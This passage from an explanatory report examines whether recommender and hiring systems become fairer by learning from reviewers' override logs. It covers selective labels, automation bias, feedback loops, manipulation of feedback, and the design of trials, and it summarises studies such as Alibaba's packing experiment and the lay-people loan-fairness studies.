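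Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* says the change helped send an extra 2,500 posts to human review in the 30 days from 25 February to 27 March 2023, when the software would previously have removed them. The Oversight Board's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content* (2025) cites a Meta figure of 1,000 posts for 21 March to 18 April 2023. The periods overlap by only a week, so both figures may be right. Neither shows how many of the posts reviewers allowed.

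Similar mistakes continued. In October and November 2024, during and just after the annual awareness campaign, Meta removed posts about breast cancer by 15 people. Six posts contained drawings of symptoms, five showed mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and four shared personal experiences of the disease. Meta restored all 15 after the Board raised them, and Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) confirms that the removals were errors. The Board published its decision on 15 May 2025, almost four years after the improvements.

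Fifteen appeals that reached the Board can't show how often the software still gets such posts wrong. In its first breast cancer case, the Board had recommended that Meta continually audit a representative sample of automated removals, which would have provided an error rate. The Board considers that Meta never addressed this recommendation. A job platform that routes slates to reviewers similarly needs to audit a random sample of the slates that its rule did not route, because problems the software fails to detect will never trigger a review.

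## How can learning from overrides make a recommender less fair?

A recommender can become less fair by learning from its override log, even if every override was right. Reviewers correct only what they notice, and engineers may treat everything else as satisfactory when they retrain the model. Biased or dishonest overrides make the problem worse. Each risk below has a partial safeguard.

| Risk | Safeguard | Main cost |
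|---|---|---|
| Reviewers never see people the system wrongly rejected | Review a random sample of rejections | Much of the time goes on correct rejections |
| Reviewers follow the score | Ask for their judgement before showing it | Slower reviews |
| Engineers count acceptances as confirmation | Mark where each label came from | Fewer labels to train on |
| The model copies a bias that reviewers share | Keep a comparison model free of override data | A second model, and some slates left uncorrected |
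| Repairs for one group displace another | Record who loses places, by group | More use of sensitive data |
| Somebody shapes the log on purpose | Limit each reviewer's weight | Lost information from honest reviewers |

### People whom reviewers never see

Suppose groups X and Y each have 1,000 applicants, 300 of whom are qualified. The system shortlists 300 people from X and 200 from Y.

| | X | Y |
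|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted and qualified | 240 | 150 |
| Shortlisted but not qualified | 60 | 50 |
| Rejected but qualified | 60 | 150 |
| Rejected and not qualified | 640 | 650 |

The system shortlists 80% of the qualified people in group X and only 50% of those in Y. Reviewers who see only the shortlist can't discover this. If they catch every mistake on it, they record 60 unqualified people from X and 50 from Y, but none of the 210 qualified people the system missed. Unqualified people make up 20% of X's shortlist and 25% of Y's, so an engineer reading the log might conclude that the system's standard for Y is too low. A model trained on these corrections could then shortlist even fewer people from Y.

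Researchers call this the problem of selective labels, because earlier decisions determine whose outcomes become known. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that this kind of gap is always zero if analysts measure it only among the people accepted. Those people were all shortlisted, so the shortlisting rate for the qualified ones is 100% in both groups.

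Lenders often estimate the missing outcomes instead, which *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) calls "reject inference". This takes no reviewer time but can hide the problem. If a model estimates that 10% of the rejected people in each group were qualified, it adds 70 qualified people in X and 80 in Y. The system then seems to shortlist 77% of qualified people in X (240 of 310) and 65% in Y (150 of 230), so the gap appears to shrink from 30 points to 12. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that a system trained to reduce the estimated gap may exploit such errors without reducing the real gap.

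De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that standard corrections for biased samples often fail when past decisions determine which outcomes are observed. They propose filling in missing labels with experts' decisions where the experts are consistent. That could help with clear cases, but it would also copy any prejudice the experts share.

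Wrong labels don't always harm the disadvantaged group. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) found that wrong labels worsened fairness when they made that group's fraud rate look higher and improved it when they made the rate look lower.

### What a random sample can show

Reviewing a random 5% of the rejections would reveal the gap. Reviewers would read 35 applications from X and 40 from Y, and would find on average 3 and 7.5 qualified people. Multiplying these averages by 20 gives the true totals of 60 and 150.

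A single sample could be far off, though. In about 97% of samples, reviewers would find between 0 and 6 qualified people in X and between 3 and 12 in Y, which would give estimates of 0 to 120 for X and 60 to 240 for Y. In about 8% of samples, reviewers would find at least as many missed people in X as in Y, so the gap would not show up.

The 75 reviews would take just over eight hours at R-07's pace. By a standard approximation, they would have only about a one-in-three chance of showing a statistically significant gap. Reviewing 15% of the rejections would raise that chance to about 80% but take 25 hours. A platform can also combine small samples from several vacancies if the model hasn't changed in between.

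These figures assume that reviewers judge everyone correctly. If reviewers mistook 5% of the unqualified people for qualified ones, each group's estimate would rise by about 32 people, which is more than half the true number for X.

### What happens over many rounds

Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2020), in *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*, simulated a recommender learning one user's tastes. In each of 200 rounds, the software showed an item, the simulated user labelled it relevant or irrelevant, and the model retrained. The researchers ran the simulation 40 times for each of three ways of choosing items:

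- filtering, which favoured items the model expected the user to like;
- active learning, which chose items the model was least sure about;
- random selection.

Filtering made the model increasingly restrictive. It also enlarged the model's "blind spot", the relevant items it rated less than 50% likely to be relevant. Random selection had no significant effect. With filtering, the blind spot contained 4% of relevant items in invented data and 75% in a similar simulation with real film ratings. A filtered model can learn that an item it recommended was irrelevant, but it has no chance to learn that an item it hid was relevant.

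The filtered model also shifted more when the simulated user responded more often. Reviewing the same shortlist more diligently may therefore worsen the problems caused by selective review. But the simulation used a simple classifier and one user at a time, so its percentages shouldn't be applied to a job platform.

Later simulations cover whole markets. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) simulated an online shop whose recommenders were repeatedly retrained on the purchases that followed. Most of the recommenders concentrated sales on fewer products, and people who bought little hardly explored more than before. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) discusses the related finding that individuals may explore more while total demand becomes more concentrated. A platform that checks only each shopper's recommendations could therefore miss the harm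 to small sellers.

Fairness repairs can survive repeated retraining, but not in every case. In *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026) ran 50 rounds of retraining with eight algorithms and four datasets of films, music and consumer products. In each round, every simulated user picked one of 30 recommended items at random and rated it, usually favourably. The researchers tested one re-ranking repair that moved less popular items up and another that matched the mix of popular and unpopular items to each user's past choices.

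On a film dataset with many ratings per user, the repairs reduced popularity bias throughout, but only when the researchers weighted them heavily. On a product dataset with fewer ratings per user, the benefits were often small, and with one algorithm fairness could decline over time. Fairness here meant that the system was equally good at recommending popular and unpopular items, which is quite different from fairness to applicants. Holzleitner and colleagues also cite Akpinar and co-authors' simulation of a network that suggests professional contacts, in which repairs improved overall fairness but minority groups remained disadvantaged in the long run.

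*Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a systematic review, notes that researchers evaluate most methods for reducing bias on a single round of training and testing, which can't reveal problems that build up over later rounds.

### When silence counts as agreement

Suppose reviewers see 100 pairs like A and B, in which the model scores one person 0.6 lower only because of a career break. Reviewers override 30 of these rankings and leave 70 alone. If engineers store the 70 as preferences for the person without the break, pairwise training will settle where the model predicts that preference 70% of the time:

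gap = ln(0.70 / 0.30) ≈ 0.85

The penalty grows from 0.6 to 0.85, even though all 30 overrides went against it. Training would reduce the penalty only if reviewers overrode more than about 35% of these pairs.

Automation bias makes this more likely because reviewers who see a suggestion often adopt it. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to assign themes to quotations from community conversations. Five people labelled each quotation, and the researchers kept the labels that at least three chose. For conversations about health and vaccines, these matched 40% of GPT-4's labels when people saw no suggestions, and 81–87% when they saw GPT-4's labels first, depending on how the page displayed them.

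The model then appeared much better than it was. Its average F1 score, which combines how many of its labels are right with how many it misses, was 0.47 against the independent labels and 0.79 against the labels it had influenced. All five people also agreed more often. People with suggestions didn't work faster, so the times recorded in an override log aren't a reliable way to detect this influence.

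The evidence is mixed. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) reports that people labelling hateful posts agreed with one another about as much with a model's hints (0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement) as without them (0.57). But the same people had already worked with the hints, so they may have absorbed the model's standards.

Detailed record-keeping can also encourage reviewers to accept a system's output. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Some participants had to type the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong. They accepted more wrong figures than the others but changed fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. An override log that requires a reason, a standard and a comment for every change, but nothing for an acceptance, creates the same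 incentive. A platform can also ask for reasons for a random sample of acceptances, though this gives reviewers more work.

Participants in the same experiment caught 82% of misspelt numbers but only 31% of the errors they had to understand the rules to spot. Unfair rankings are probably more like the second kind, since a score of 1.4 doesn't look wrong by itself.

Engineers can get some independent labels by collecting people's judgements before showing them the score. They also need to record whether each label was made before or after the score appeared, or inferred from a lack of action. They can then test the model only on the independent labels and leave the inferred ones out of training. This may discard most of the log, but a larger dataset and a better accuracy score don't justify keeping unchecked acceptances. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022), which studied models retrained on a mixture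 of human labels and their own outputs, found that accuracy could rise while bias increased.

### Copying the reviewers' own bias

The earlier experiments on reviewers showed that people bring their own preferences to these decisions, and training a model on the decisions can amplify those preferences. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) briefly showed 50 people sets of 12 faces and asked whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half the sets were sad, but people answered "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers classified sets as sad 65% of the time.

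The researchers traced this to inconsistent labels. When they trained the network on accurate labels with 3% switched towards "sad", its bias was also three percentage points. When they used random labels with the same slight tilt, it classified every set as sad. If nothing else predicts the labels, a model is most accurate when it always gives the more common one. A similar effect can occur in rankings. If inconsistent reviewers slightly favour people without career breaks, the model may learn a small penalty for career breaks, which is enough to put B below an otherwise identical applicant every time.

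New participants then worked with the biased network. They gave their own answer, saw the network's, and could then change theirs. Before this stage, they answered "sad" 49.9% of the time. During it, an average of 56.3% of their first answers were "sad", rising to 61.4% in the last block. Participants who saw other people's answers instead didn't become more biased.

So asking reviewers to judge first protects them from the score on that case, but not from what they have learned from hundreds of earlier scores. A platform could check for drift by having some reviewers work without scores for long periods. This would give up some of the benefit of the scores, because people in these experiments who worked with an accurate AI made better judgements. The task used faces shown for half a second, so the effect could be much smaller for a reviewer who spends six minutes on two CVs.

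### Could small failures cascade?

Kennedy and colleagues argue that these problems could combine in a "cascade" failure, where several apparently trivial errors build on each other. For example, a reviewer who misjudges the quality of some data may make the recommender's results worse. If nobody notices quickly, the system learns from people's responses to those results and gets worse still. They warn that in the worst case this could lead to model collapse, in which a model degrades by training on its own outputs.

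Their three-page article is a position paper with no new data. The experiments above support individual links in the chain but don't show the whole chain in a deployed recommender. Feedback loops can also stabilize. In a simulation in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), users left a platform when its recommendations didn't serve them, and new users replaced them. One group shrank from 504 people to 89 over 10,000 steps and then stayed at that size. That outcome is still bad for the group, and a monitor that checks only for continuing decline would miss it.

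### The groups people notice

Suppose reviewers know that the model penalises career breaks but don't know that it also underrates foreign degrees. People with foreign degrees hold 10% of all places on the slates but 30% of tenth places, because the model scores many of them only just high enough to be included. If reviewers make 100 swaps at tenth place to help people with career breaks, about 30 of the people removed will have foreign degrees. Pairwise training on these swaps then lowers the scores of people similar to those removed.

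Platforms often scrutinize some users more than others. Kennedy and colleagues cite a review of Meta's moderation in Israel and Palestine, which found that its software detected potentially violating Arabic posts at much higher rates than Hebrew ones. This was probably because Meta had a hostile-speech classifier for Arabic but not for Hebrew. They also cite research showing that platforms concentrate human oversight on high-value accounts. If a platform learned mainly from corrections to those accounts, its recommender could become more accurate for prominent people without improving for everyone else.

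Before training on a batch of overrides, engineers can count who gained and who lost places. This requires data on every group, including those nobody was trying to help, and more staff will have to handle sensitive information. A random sample can reveal an overlooked group, but if that group made up a tenth of those rejected, the sample of 75 rejections would include only seven or eight of its members.

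*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) recommends showing more varied items where the system is unsure what people want, because groups that generate little data otherwise keep getting poor recommendations. This does little harm on a music service, where a bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of a listener's time. It can do more harm in hiring, where a candidate added for variety takes one of only ten places on an employer's slate.

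### Shaping the log on purpose

If overrides train the model, people who benefit from its recommendations have a reason to influence the log. A recruiter could record a favour to a friend as a fairness judgement so that it enters the training data. Staff may also record disagreement for legal protection, and Colorado's rules give employers some reason to do this. A software supplier worried about liability could reclassify fairness overrides as personal preference, and a seller could flag competitors' products.

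De Toni, Consonni and colleagues (2026) point out in *With a Little Help From My Friends* that coordinated users can exploit feedback buttons, including those a platform provides for safety. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering* found that a common type of recommender, which suggests what similar users liked, is highly susceptible to manipulation by vendors. *Hijacking online reviews* (2026) cites research by Pescetelli and co-authors in which a single malicious bot influenced a group's behaviour through a recommender.

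*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for systems trained on people's comparisons. In the worst case, one dishonest person can make the trained system almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, someone gains influence over the features that matter to people by exaggerating a preference about a feature that matters to no one.

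Using a median instead of an average reduces this influence. Suppose four reviewers' judgements imply career-break penalties of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.1, and a fifth reviewer exaggerates, implying 5. The average is 1.04, but the median is 0.1. However, a median would also discard R-07's judgement if R-07 were the only reviewer to have noticed a real problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, with ten people, a method that gives nobody any reason to lie may achieve only a tenth of the best possible average benefit. Their own median-based method does better, but it requires further assumptions and leaves people a small incentive to lie.

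A fixed cap treats good and bad reviewers alike. *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems* (2008) describes an alternative that limits the total damage any person can do but gives people more influence as their ratings prove informative. For fairness, a platform would have to use planted cases to judge how informative each reviewer's corrections are. But according to IGERT, a US research training programme, Resnick and Sami proved in 2008 that a recommender able to resist *n* fake raters must, in the worst case, discard about log *n* units of information from each genuine one.

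A platform can also measure a reviewer's influence directly. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (2024), which studied users who edited playlists to promote a song, uses the ratio of a group's effect on recommendations to its share of the data. A ratio above 1 means the group has disproportionate influence. Engineers could adapt this method by retraining the recommender without one reviewer's overrides and counting how many rankings change.

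Disproportionate influence can sometimes help. In a simulation in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025), a large group of users deliberately interacted with niche items. Recommendations for people with niche tastes improved significantly, and overall accuracy hardly changed. A platform that discarded all coordinated feedback would lose helpful corrections like these, so it should investigate clusters of similar overrides before removing them.

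### A model that never learns from overrides

Engineers can check whether overrides have improved a recommender by comparing it with a second model that never trains on override data. The second model runs in the background, and both models rank the same randomly reviewed applicants. If the model trained on overrides finds fewer of the qualified people in Y, the engineers should stop using the overrides until they know why. They should repeat the comparison after each retraining, since a feedback loop may take several rounds to do visible harm.

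Leaving out the override labels does not fully remove the overrides' influence from the second model, because outcomes such as B's interview also enter the ordinary data. Engineers could drop every slate that a reviewer changed, but nobody objected to the remaining slates, so the model would learn mainly from cases where the system already looked right.

A platform could instead choose some slates at random and never apply overrides to them. In a shop, a few uncorrected slates do little harm. On a job platform, they would leave some applicants with rankings that a reviewer would have called unfair, which is hard to justify and may be unlawful. Training the comparison model only on data from before the overrides began avoids that harm, but the model becomes less useful as jobs and applicants change.

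## Do systems improve after learning from override logs?

Systems sometimes improve after learning from override logs, but the evidence that they become fairer is weak. In two studies, researchers retrained a loan model on lay people's judgements. Gaps between groups shrank slightly in the first study, but gaps by gender and age grew in the second. The best experiment on learning from people's corrections took place in warehouses and measured efficiency, not fairness. The best experiment on fairness in a working recommender tested a fixed rule, so the system had not learned from overrides.

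### What would count as evidence

To tell whether learning from overrides improved a system, a platform needs to compare it with a version running at the same time that did not learn from them. Jobindex shows why a before-and-after comparison is not enough. Its model stayed the same for 27 months, yet the ratio of women's to men's selection rates among its top picks rose by about 0.002 a month, or roughly 0.055 in all. Kaya and Bogers suspect that the mix of CVs in the database changed. If Jobindex had retrained its model on overrides halfway through, part of that rise would have looked like an effect of the retraining.

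The platform should measure fairness on applicants whom no reviewer labelled, such as people with career breaks other than B. It should also break down the results by type of job. Among the candidates whom Jobindex's recruiters contacted, the ratio of women's to men's selection rates was 1.39 for executive jobs and 0.37 for telecommunications. The average could improve while fairness declined in many of the 87 job categories.

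Later outcomes matter too. A retrained model might fill its slates with people like B, which would make the slates look fairer, but employers might not interview any of them. Outcomes can't replace the fairness measurements, though, because employers may share the model's bias.

### Why a falling override rate proves little

Companies can easily count overrides, and it is tempting to read a fall as progress. But the rate depends on the reviewers as well as the system. If reviewers never change a fair slate,

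override rate = share of slates that are unfair × share of those that reviewers catch

Suppose the rate falls from 5% to 3%. The table shows three possible explanations.

| | Unfair slates | Caught by reviewers | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| The system improved | 6% | 50% | 3% |
| Reviewers became less attentive | 10% | 30% | 3% |
| The system got worse and reviewers deferred to it more | 15% | 20% | 3% |

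Reviewers can become less attentive when a system really does improve. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI, but with higher-quality AI they did worse than inexperienced recruiters. Dell'Acqua calls this "falling asleep at the wheel".

Asking for feedback may also change how people see a system. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) cites research on human teams in which people trusted the process more, and were more confident that the decision was right, when they felt their feedback had been considered. Reviewers who know engineers train the system on their overrides might therefore object less often, even if the training has had no effect.

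Planted test cases can help separate these explanations. If reviewers catch 30% of planted unfair slates and override 3% of real slates, about 10% of real slates are probably unfair. This estimate will be too low if the planted cases are easier to spot than real unfair slates.

### Applicants on the same slate compete

Using the new model to rank a random half of the applicants with career breaks, then comparing their results with the other half's, would exaggerate the model's benefit, because each applicant who gains a place takes it from someone else.

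Suppose one place is left on a slate. B and C, who both have career breaks, each have a 20% chance of getting it, and the other applicants share the remaining 60%. In the trial, the new model doubles B's weight and leaves C's unchanged. B's chance rises to 33% and C's falls to 17%, so the benefit appears to be about 17 percentage points. But if the platform used the new model for everyone, B and C would each have a 29% chance, a gain of only 9 points. The other applicants' share would fall to 43%, and the trial would miss this loss if it followed only people with career breaks.

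*Two-Sided Prioritized Ranking* (2025) describes the same problem in online marketplaces, where a customer who books one option does not book the others on the page. Simple trials that randomise individual items overstate the effect, especially when the competing items are near the top, where people look most. The paper proposes reordering the lists so that treated items are prominent in one group of searches and untreated items are prominent in another.

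An easier option for a job platform is to randomise whole vacancies, so that every applicant for a vacancy gets the same model. Analysts can then count the applicants who lose places as well as those who gain them.

### When both versions learn from the same data

Randomising vacancies does not keep the two models independent if both continue to learn. Suppose the model trained on overrides puts more people like B on its slates, and some get interviews. If those interviews enter a shared database, the ordinary model will learn from them too. The two models become more alike, and the trial understates the overrides' effect.

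Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, use "symbiosis bias" to describe the distortion that arises when algorithms being compared learn from each other's data. They found signs of it in a test on a large commercial recommender, where some countries got a new algorithm that promoted recently published content and others kept the old one. People in the countries with the old algorithm engaged more with the promoted content if their tastes had previously overlapped with those of people in the countries with the new one, apparently because the old algorithm had learned from what the new one showed. The bias can also be uneven, because one algorithm may benefit more from the shared data than the other.

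One solution is to train each model only on data from its own group in the trial. Each model then has less data to learn from, which can make both worse, and by different amounts if the groups are unequal in size. Brennan and colleagues describe a remedy that uses two small groups of equal size and leaves everyone else out of the analysis. This would be hard with fairness overrides because they are rare. If a platform collects 500 overrides a year and puts 10% of its slates in each group, each group will produce only about 50.

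Another solution is to randomise clusters of similar users, so that each model learns mostly from its own group. A job platform could randomise by occupation, since data about nurses are of little use for ranking electricians. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) notes that complete isolation is often infeasible.

The simplest approach is to train one model on existing overrides, train another without them, and change neither during the trial. This avoids the contamination but can't reveal feedback loops that take several rounds of retraining to develop.

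### How many applicants a trial needs

Suppose employers contact 18% of applicants with career breaks under the ordinary model, and the platform hopes to raise this to 20%. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference:

people in each arm ≈ 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

The trial needs about 6,200 people in each of its two groups. This comes from 16 × 0.19 × 0.81 / 0.02², where 0.19 is the average of the two rates and 0.02 is the difference between them.

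If 30 of the 200 applicants for each vacancy have had a career break, each arm needs about 205 vacancies. The true number is higher, because applicants for the same vacancy face the same employer and their results tend to be alike. A correlation of only 0.01 raises the requirement to about 7,900 applicants with career breaks, or 265 vacancies, in each arm.

Showing that the gap between two groups has narrowed takes even more people, because both groups' rates are uncertain. To detect a narrowing of two points, the platform would need about 12,300 people from each group in each arm, or roughly 49,000 in total, before allowing for the correlation.

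Jobindex's recruiters handled about 2,200 jobs a month, so a platform of that size could supply the 530 vacancies for the smaller trial in about a week. An employer with 50 vacancies a year would need more than ten years.

### The evidence, strongest designs first

No study in this table combines random assignment, learning from people's corrections and a measurement of fairness.

| Setting | Comparison | Learned from people's corrections? | Measured fairness? |
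|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba's warehouses | Random assignment | Yes | No |
| LinkedIn's candidate search | Random assignment | No, a fixed rule | Yes |
| French job recommendations | Random assignment | No, from job seekers' behaviour | No |
| Calls to a US child-welfare hotline | Past cases kept out of training | From staff decisions | Only the racial mix of cases |
| Loan decisions judged by lay people | Before and after retraining | Yes | Yes |
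| A consultancy's recruiting software | The company's own account | Yes | No figures published |

The repairs to hospital alerts and to Meta's image bank are weaker evidence than the randomised trials, because their results come from before-and-after comparisons. The repairs also corrected written rules instead of training a model.

### Packing boxes at Alibaba

The field experiment in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* is the most direct test of learning from people's departures from an algorithm's recommendations. It ran from 27 August to 9 September 2018 and covered 757 workers and 782,360 packages. The researchers randomly assigned orders to either Alibaba's usual algorithm or a new one that anticipated when workers would switch to a larger box.

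Workers switched to a larger box for 23.8% of the packages the new algorithm targeted, compared with 29.5% under the old algorithm. Average packing time fell by 4.5%.

The drop in switching is weaker evidence of improvement than it looks, because workers have less reason to switch when the software specifies the larger box from the start, whether or not that box is a good choice. The packing time is better evidence, because changing the instruction does not automatically make packing faster.

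A job platform that changed slates before reviewers saw them would reduce its override rate in the same way, whether or not the changes were fair. Alibaba could check whether its change had helped by timing its workers, but the job platform would need an equally independent measure of fairness, such as a review of randomly chosen applicants by people who did not make the original overrides.

In experiments at Zalando, Huelden and colleagues blocked managers' price changes in a treatment group to find out what those changes were worth. The pricing algorithm did not learn from the changes, so the experiments did not test whether learning from overrides improves a system.

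### Randomised trials that measured fairness

LinkedIn's test of its re-ranking rule shows that a company can measure fairness in a randomised trial of a working recommender. But engineers wrote the rule that Geyik and colleagues tested, so the trial can't show whether the system would have learned anything from recruiters' corrections.

Google has also used randomised experiments to measure fairness in a large production recommender. In *Fairness in Recommendation Ranking through Pairwise Comparisons*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how fairly the system ranked pairs of items, then added a term to its training that rewarded fairer comparisons. Pairwise fairness improved significantly. As at LinkedIn, the engineers defined the fairness standard themselves rather than taking it from an override log.

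*Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty* (2021) describes a smaller trial at a computing conference in 2020. The researchers built a system that recommended conference papers and randomly gave each volunteer either an ordinary ranking or one designed to be fair. They tested whether the fair ranking spread attention more evenly among papers and whether readers found it less useful. A trial like this is much easier to run than one in hiring, because little is lost when a paper misses a reader.

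### Learning between two trials in France

A platform can also use one randomised trial to design the next. *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get* (Bied, Caillou and colleagues, 2026) describes how this was done with France's public employment service. The first trial compared two existing systems and combinations of them. One system matched vacancies to job seekers' stated preferences, and the other predicted who would be hired. Job seekers responded better to the combinations.

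The researchers used these results to build new algorithms, including one that took account of which jobs people applied for and another that estimated how much each vacancy would benefit the job seeker. In the second trial, both produced clearly more clicks and applications than the original systems. The researchers did not compare groups of job seekers, and they designed the trials to choose between algorithms, not to measure the effect on employment at scale.

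The researchers also identify a limit on what a system can learn from any log of behaviour. An application shows that someone thought a job worth applying for, but not how much they stood to gain. In their model, two vacancies can be equally likely to attract an application, but one where applicants succeed 30% of the time is worth three times as much as one where they succeed 10% of the time. A system trained to predict applications would treat them alike. In the French data, this mistake left job seekers only slightly worse off.

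An override log records that a reviewer swapped an item, but not how unfair the original slate was. A model that learns only where reviewers intervene may therefore give trivial corrections as much weight as serious ones.

### Learning where experts agree

Staff decisions can contain useful information that the usual labels miss. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, using 46,544 calls to a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers decide which reports a social worker should investigate. The county's software predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home, but many children at risk need other kinds of help.

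The method finds cases where the workers would almost certainly agree, although only one worker handled each call:

1. Train a model to predict the workers' decisions.
2. Find the cases where it is at least 95% sure of the decision.
3. Check that no single worker, or small group of workers, accounts for that prediction.
4. Use the workers' decision as the label in those cases, and the recorded outcome in all the others.

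The third step matters because the hotline does not assign calls at random. A night-shift worker may handle most calls of one type, and the model could learn that person's habits as if they reflected general agreement.

De-Arteaga and colleagues then checked the new model against two outcomes not used to train it: whether the social worker found the report substantiated, and whether the family was offered services. The 25% of investigated calls that the new model scored highest included considerably more of both kinds of case than the top 25% from a model trained only on placements. The two models predicted placements about equally well.

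The racial mix hardly changed. Among the highest-scoring 25% of calls, 48.8% involved a Black child under the placement model and 50.0% under the new one. This comparison can't show whether either model was fair, because it doesn't measure which children were at risk.

The researchers also simulated 20 hospital staff deciding which emergency patients needed priority. The table shows how well each model ranked the patients, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

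| Simulated staff | Trained on outcomes only | Also trained on consistent decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Random on one group of patients, accurate on the rest | 0.796 | 0.858 |
| Half of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All of them turn away 80% of women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| All of them turn away every woman | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method works despite a good deal of prejudice, because it ignores decisions that are merely more common for one group. It fails when everyone shares a prejudice and acts on it nearly every time.

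The researchers suggest treating a large change in the gap between two groups' selection rates as a warning sign. In the simulation where the method failed, the gap between women and men shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the other cases of bias. But successfully correcting an unfair model might also produce a large shift, so someone who knows the field has to interpret it.

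The hotline data come from 2010 to 2014, before the county introduced its software, so no score influenced the workers' decisions. Reviewers in an override log have usually seen the score first, so their agreement may only reflect automation bias. The evaluation used only past cases, so it does not show that children would have been safer if the county had used the new model.

### Loan decisions judged by 58 people

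Taka and colleagues come closest to testing whether people's fairness judgements make a system fairer. In their first study, they retrained a credit model on flags from 58 lay people and tested it on 30,000 applications kept out of training. One version used all the flags, one used only the "unfair" flags, and one used the flags plus participants' views on how much each characteristic should count.

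They measured group fairness in several ways. The demographic parity ratio is the acceptance rate of the least accepted group divided by that of the most accepted. It improved for gender, marital status and age in all three versions, by 2.0% on average. The equal opportunity difference, the gap between groups in how often the model accepts people who would repay, shrank by 7.0% on average. Accuracy fell by up to 2.5%, from 66.59% to 64.95%.

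These percentages are relative to small starting values. The parity ratio for age rose only from 0.46 to 0.47, so the most accepted age group was still more than twice as likely to get a loan as the least accepted. Some other measures got worse. The Theil index, which measures how unevenly a model's decisions benefit individuals, rose by 1.1% to 6.9%.

Taka and colleagues compared the retrained models only with the original one and gave no margins of error for the changes. Comparing them with a model retrained on the same number of randomly reversed decisions would have shown how much of the improvement came from participants' judgement. This comparison matters because reversing labels at random can also make a model less accurate and its decisions more even.

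Retraining can reduce accuracy even when it doesn't rely on lay people's flags. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (2025) reports a general decline in accuracy after models were retrained on corrected versions of software-generated pairs of similar people. The researchers repeated the retraining five times, which gives a better idea of how much results vary by chance.

Taka and colleagues also trained a separate model for each participant. About a quarter of participants worsened the gender parity ratio in their own model. Their age, gender and ethnicity did not explain who did so.

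### Loan decisions judged by 66 people

Unlike participants in the first study, the 66 people in the second could see the effects of their flags. Each had 20 minutes to review 100 applications. After every flag, the software retrained that person's own model and updated its fairness measures on the screen. Participants could undo their last change if they disliked the result.

The researchers then combined everyone's feedback in one shared model. They calculated three fairness measures for each characteristic, once using only the flags and once using both the flags and the weights. Ten of the 12 results for gender and age were worse than before, while five of the six for marital status were better. The table gives the parity ratios from both studies.

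| | 58 people: before | After | 66 people: before | After, flags only | After, flags and weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| Marital status | 0.65 | 0.66–0.68 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Age | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.53 |

For age, the ratio fell by 7.5% with the flags alone and by 22.9% with the weights. Taka and colleagues consider the result for gender still fair because the ratio stayed above 0.8, but it did so only without the weights. Accuracy fell from 69.9% to 69.2% with the flags alone and to 68.0% with the weights.

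### Why the two studies may differ

The most likely explanation is that participants were improving their own models and never saw the shared one. For age, the average odds difference, which combines the gaps between age groups in the rates of correct and mistaken acceptances, shrank by 5% to 7% on average in the personal models but grew by 13% to 24% in the shared model. Each flag was a response to one person's model, which had already changed after that person's earlier flags, so it may have made little sense when combined with everyone else's flags.

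Repeated cases with possibly conflicting labels were a problem in the first study and probably a bigger one in the second, because 66 people chose from only 100 applications instead of 1,000.

Participants may have been pursuing a kind of fairness that the parity ratio does not measure. Before starting, 31 of the 66 said that people should be treated the same whether or not they belong to a legally protected group, while 25 preferred to avoid disadvantaging protected groups. To measure equal treatment, the researchers checked how often a decision stayed the same when they changed only an applicant's gender, marital status or age. This measure improved slightly in four of six comparisons. Thirty-five participants also mentioned looking through applications and judging them intuitively.

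The second model started fairer, with a parity ratio for gender of 0.85, so it had less room to improve. It was also trained on 10,000 applications instead of 70,000 and tested on only 1,000. If an age group had 100 people in that test and the model accepted half of them, the margin of error on the group's acceptance rate would be about ten percentage points either way. Both versions were tested on the same applicants, so some of this error cancels out, but small changes could still be due to chance.

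Time pressure probably affected the quality of the feedback, and the researchers recommend allowing at least an hour. Time pressure can't fully explain the difference between the groups, because both had 20 minutes, though the second group had more information to take in.

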